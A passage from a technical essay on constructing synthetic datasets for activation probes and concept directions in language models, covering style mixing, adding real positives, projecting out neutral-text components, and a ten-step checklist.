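Writing the set in several styles may help a difference of means less than it helps a trained probe, because a probe can learn to ignore a feature that varies within both the positives and the negatives, while averaging only dilutes it. Suppose each style adds its own incidental difference between positives and negatives, and these differences are equal in length and orthogonal. Averaging over the plain style and four others then shrinks the incidental difference to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its length in a single style. If each style needs as many texts as the original set, the full set is five times as large.

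A few real positives can also help, even if there are too few to use alone. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and had it write more. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations and tested them on other real emails. Doubling the number of positives with generated emails raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average. Their recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.104. Doubling the real emails instead would have produced about the same gains.

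Tripling the positives worked best on average across all 13 types of probe, but sets 10 or 20 times the original size made performance worse, especially with very few real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to overfit to GPT-4o-mini's style.

The imbalance formula makes this plausible. When generated emails double the number of positives, half of the positives come from GPT-4o-mini. All the negatives were real emails, so the imbalance in authorship is 0.5. It rises to 0.95 when there are 20 times as many positives as in the original set. Generating the same share of the negatives would balance authorship, though Tyagi and Heimersheim did not try this.

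The type of probe also mattered. The probe closest to a difference of means, which compares each text with the average positive and the average negative, got much worse as the share of generated emails grew. Probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more specific parts, kept improving even at 20 times. About one generated text per real one is therefore a sensible starting point for a concept direction, although spam is a fairly easy concept.

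Real negatives are often plentiful. With 1 to 10 real spam emails, using many negatives instead of one per positive raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045. On text messages, a different kind of spam, the gain was only 0.012 and recall fell slightly. Extra negatives reduce the noise in the average of the negatives, but the noise from having only a few positives remains.

### Projecting out what varies in neutral text

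Researchers can also correct a direction after computing it. Sofroniew and colleagues did this by projecting out the main components of their neutral dialogues, because features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the activations along their emotion directions. Van der Ben and colleagues give the formula:

v = u − Σₖ (u · pₖ) pₖ

Here u is the direction before the correction and v is the direction after it. The vectors p₁, p₂ and so on are the leading principal components of the neutral activations, with just enough included to explain half of the variance. Each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The dot product u · pₖ is the amount of u that lies along pₖ, and the subtraction removes it.

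This requires very little data. Van der Ben and colleagues used only 40 neutral stories from each generator and applied the same correction to all 171 emotions.

Whether it removes a style depends on whether that style varies among the neutral texts. Suppose that the direction contains the concept's shift, with length 1.0, a part of 0.6 from long sentences, and a part of 0.75 from white knuckles, all at right angles:

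u = c + 0.6·s + 0.75·w

If sentence length varies across the neutral texts, s may be among the leading components, and the projection then removes it. But if nobody in those texts has white knuckles, the texts do not vary along w. No component then points along w, so u · pₖ contains nothing from w and the whole 0.75 remains. The cosine with the concept rises from 0.72 to 0.80, and adding more neutral text of the same kind would not raise it further.

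The projection also leaves in a style that appears in every neutral text, because that style doesn't vary. This matters when different models write the two sides of a set and one of them also writes all the neutral texts. Including neutral texts by both models would make authorship vary, but the difference between the models' styles might still fall outside the half of the variance that the projection removes.

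The projection can also delete part of the concept. Emotionally neutral dialogues may still vary a lot in politeness, so using them to clean a politeness direction would be a mistake. If the concept has a cosine of 0.5 with a deleted component, removing that component lowers the direction's cosine with the concept from 1 to 0.87.

So far, there is little evidence that the projection matters much. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but their qualitative findings held without it. Even after the projection, the results for arousal in van der Ben and colleagues' study depended heavily on which model wrote the stories.

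When researchers know which feature is confounding a set, they can compute its direction and remove only that direction. Xenos and colleagues did this for topic in sets they had deliberately skewed, and steering recovered completely.

### A checklist in working order

Dropping or adding texts can upset a balance that the prompts created, so the baselines are run after all changes to the texts, and again after any later change.

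| Step | Fault it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the kinds of situation and label each text with its kind | Narrow coverage | Experiments with probes (Checkervarty) |
| 2. Vary topic, length and tone between pairs | Repetition | Experiments with topic classifiers (Yu and colleagues) |
| 3. Use the same topic, length and tone for both texts in a pair | Imbalance | Reasonable; follows from the formula |
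| 4. Ask for several intensities and ordinary negatives | Caricature | Reasonable |
| 5. Drop near-duplicate pairs and read a sample of them | Repeated wording | Reasonable |
| 6. Add other styles to both sides | Reliance on one style | Experiments with deception probes (Kumar) |
| 7. Add real positives, with about one generated text for each | Generator style | Experiments with spam probes (Tyagi and Heimersheim) |
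| 8. Run the length and word baselines, then balance what they find | Surface imbalance | Reasonable; a failed baseline proves little |
| 9. Delete the direction of a known unwanted feature | A known imbalance | One steering experiment with planted imbalances |
| 10. Project out neutral-text components | Style that varies in neutral text | Reasonable; little measured benefit |
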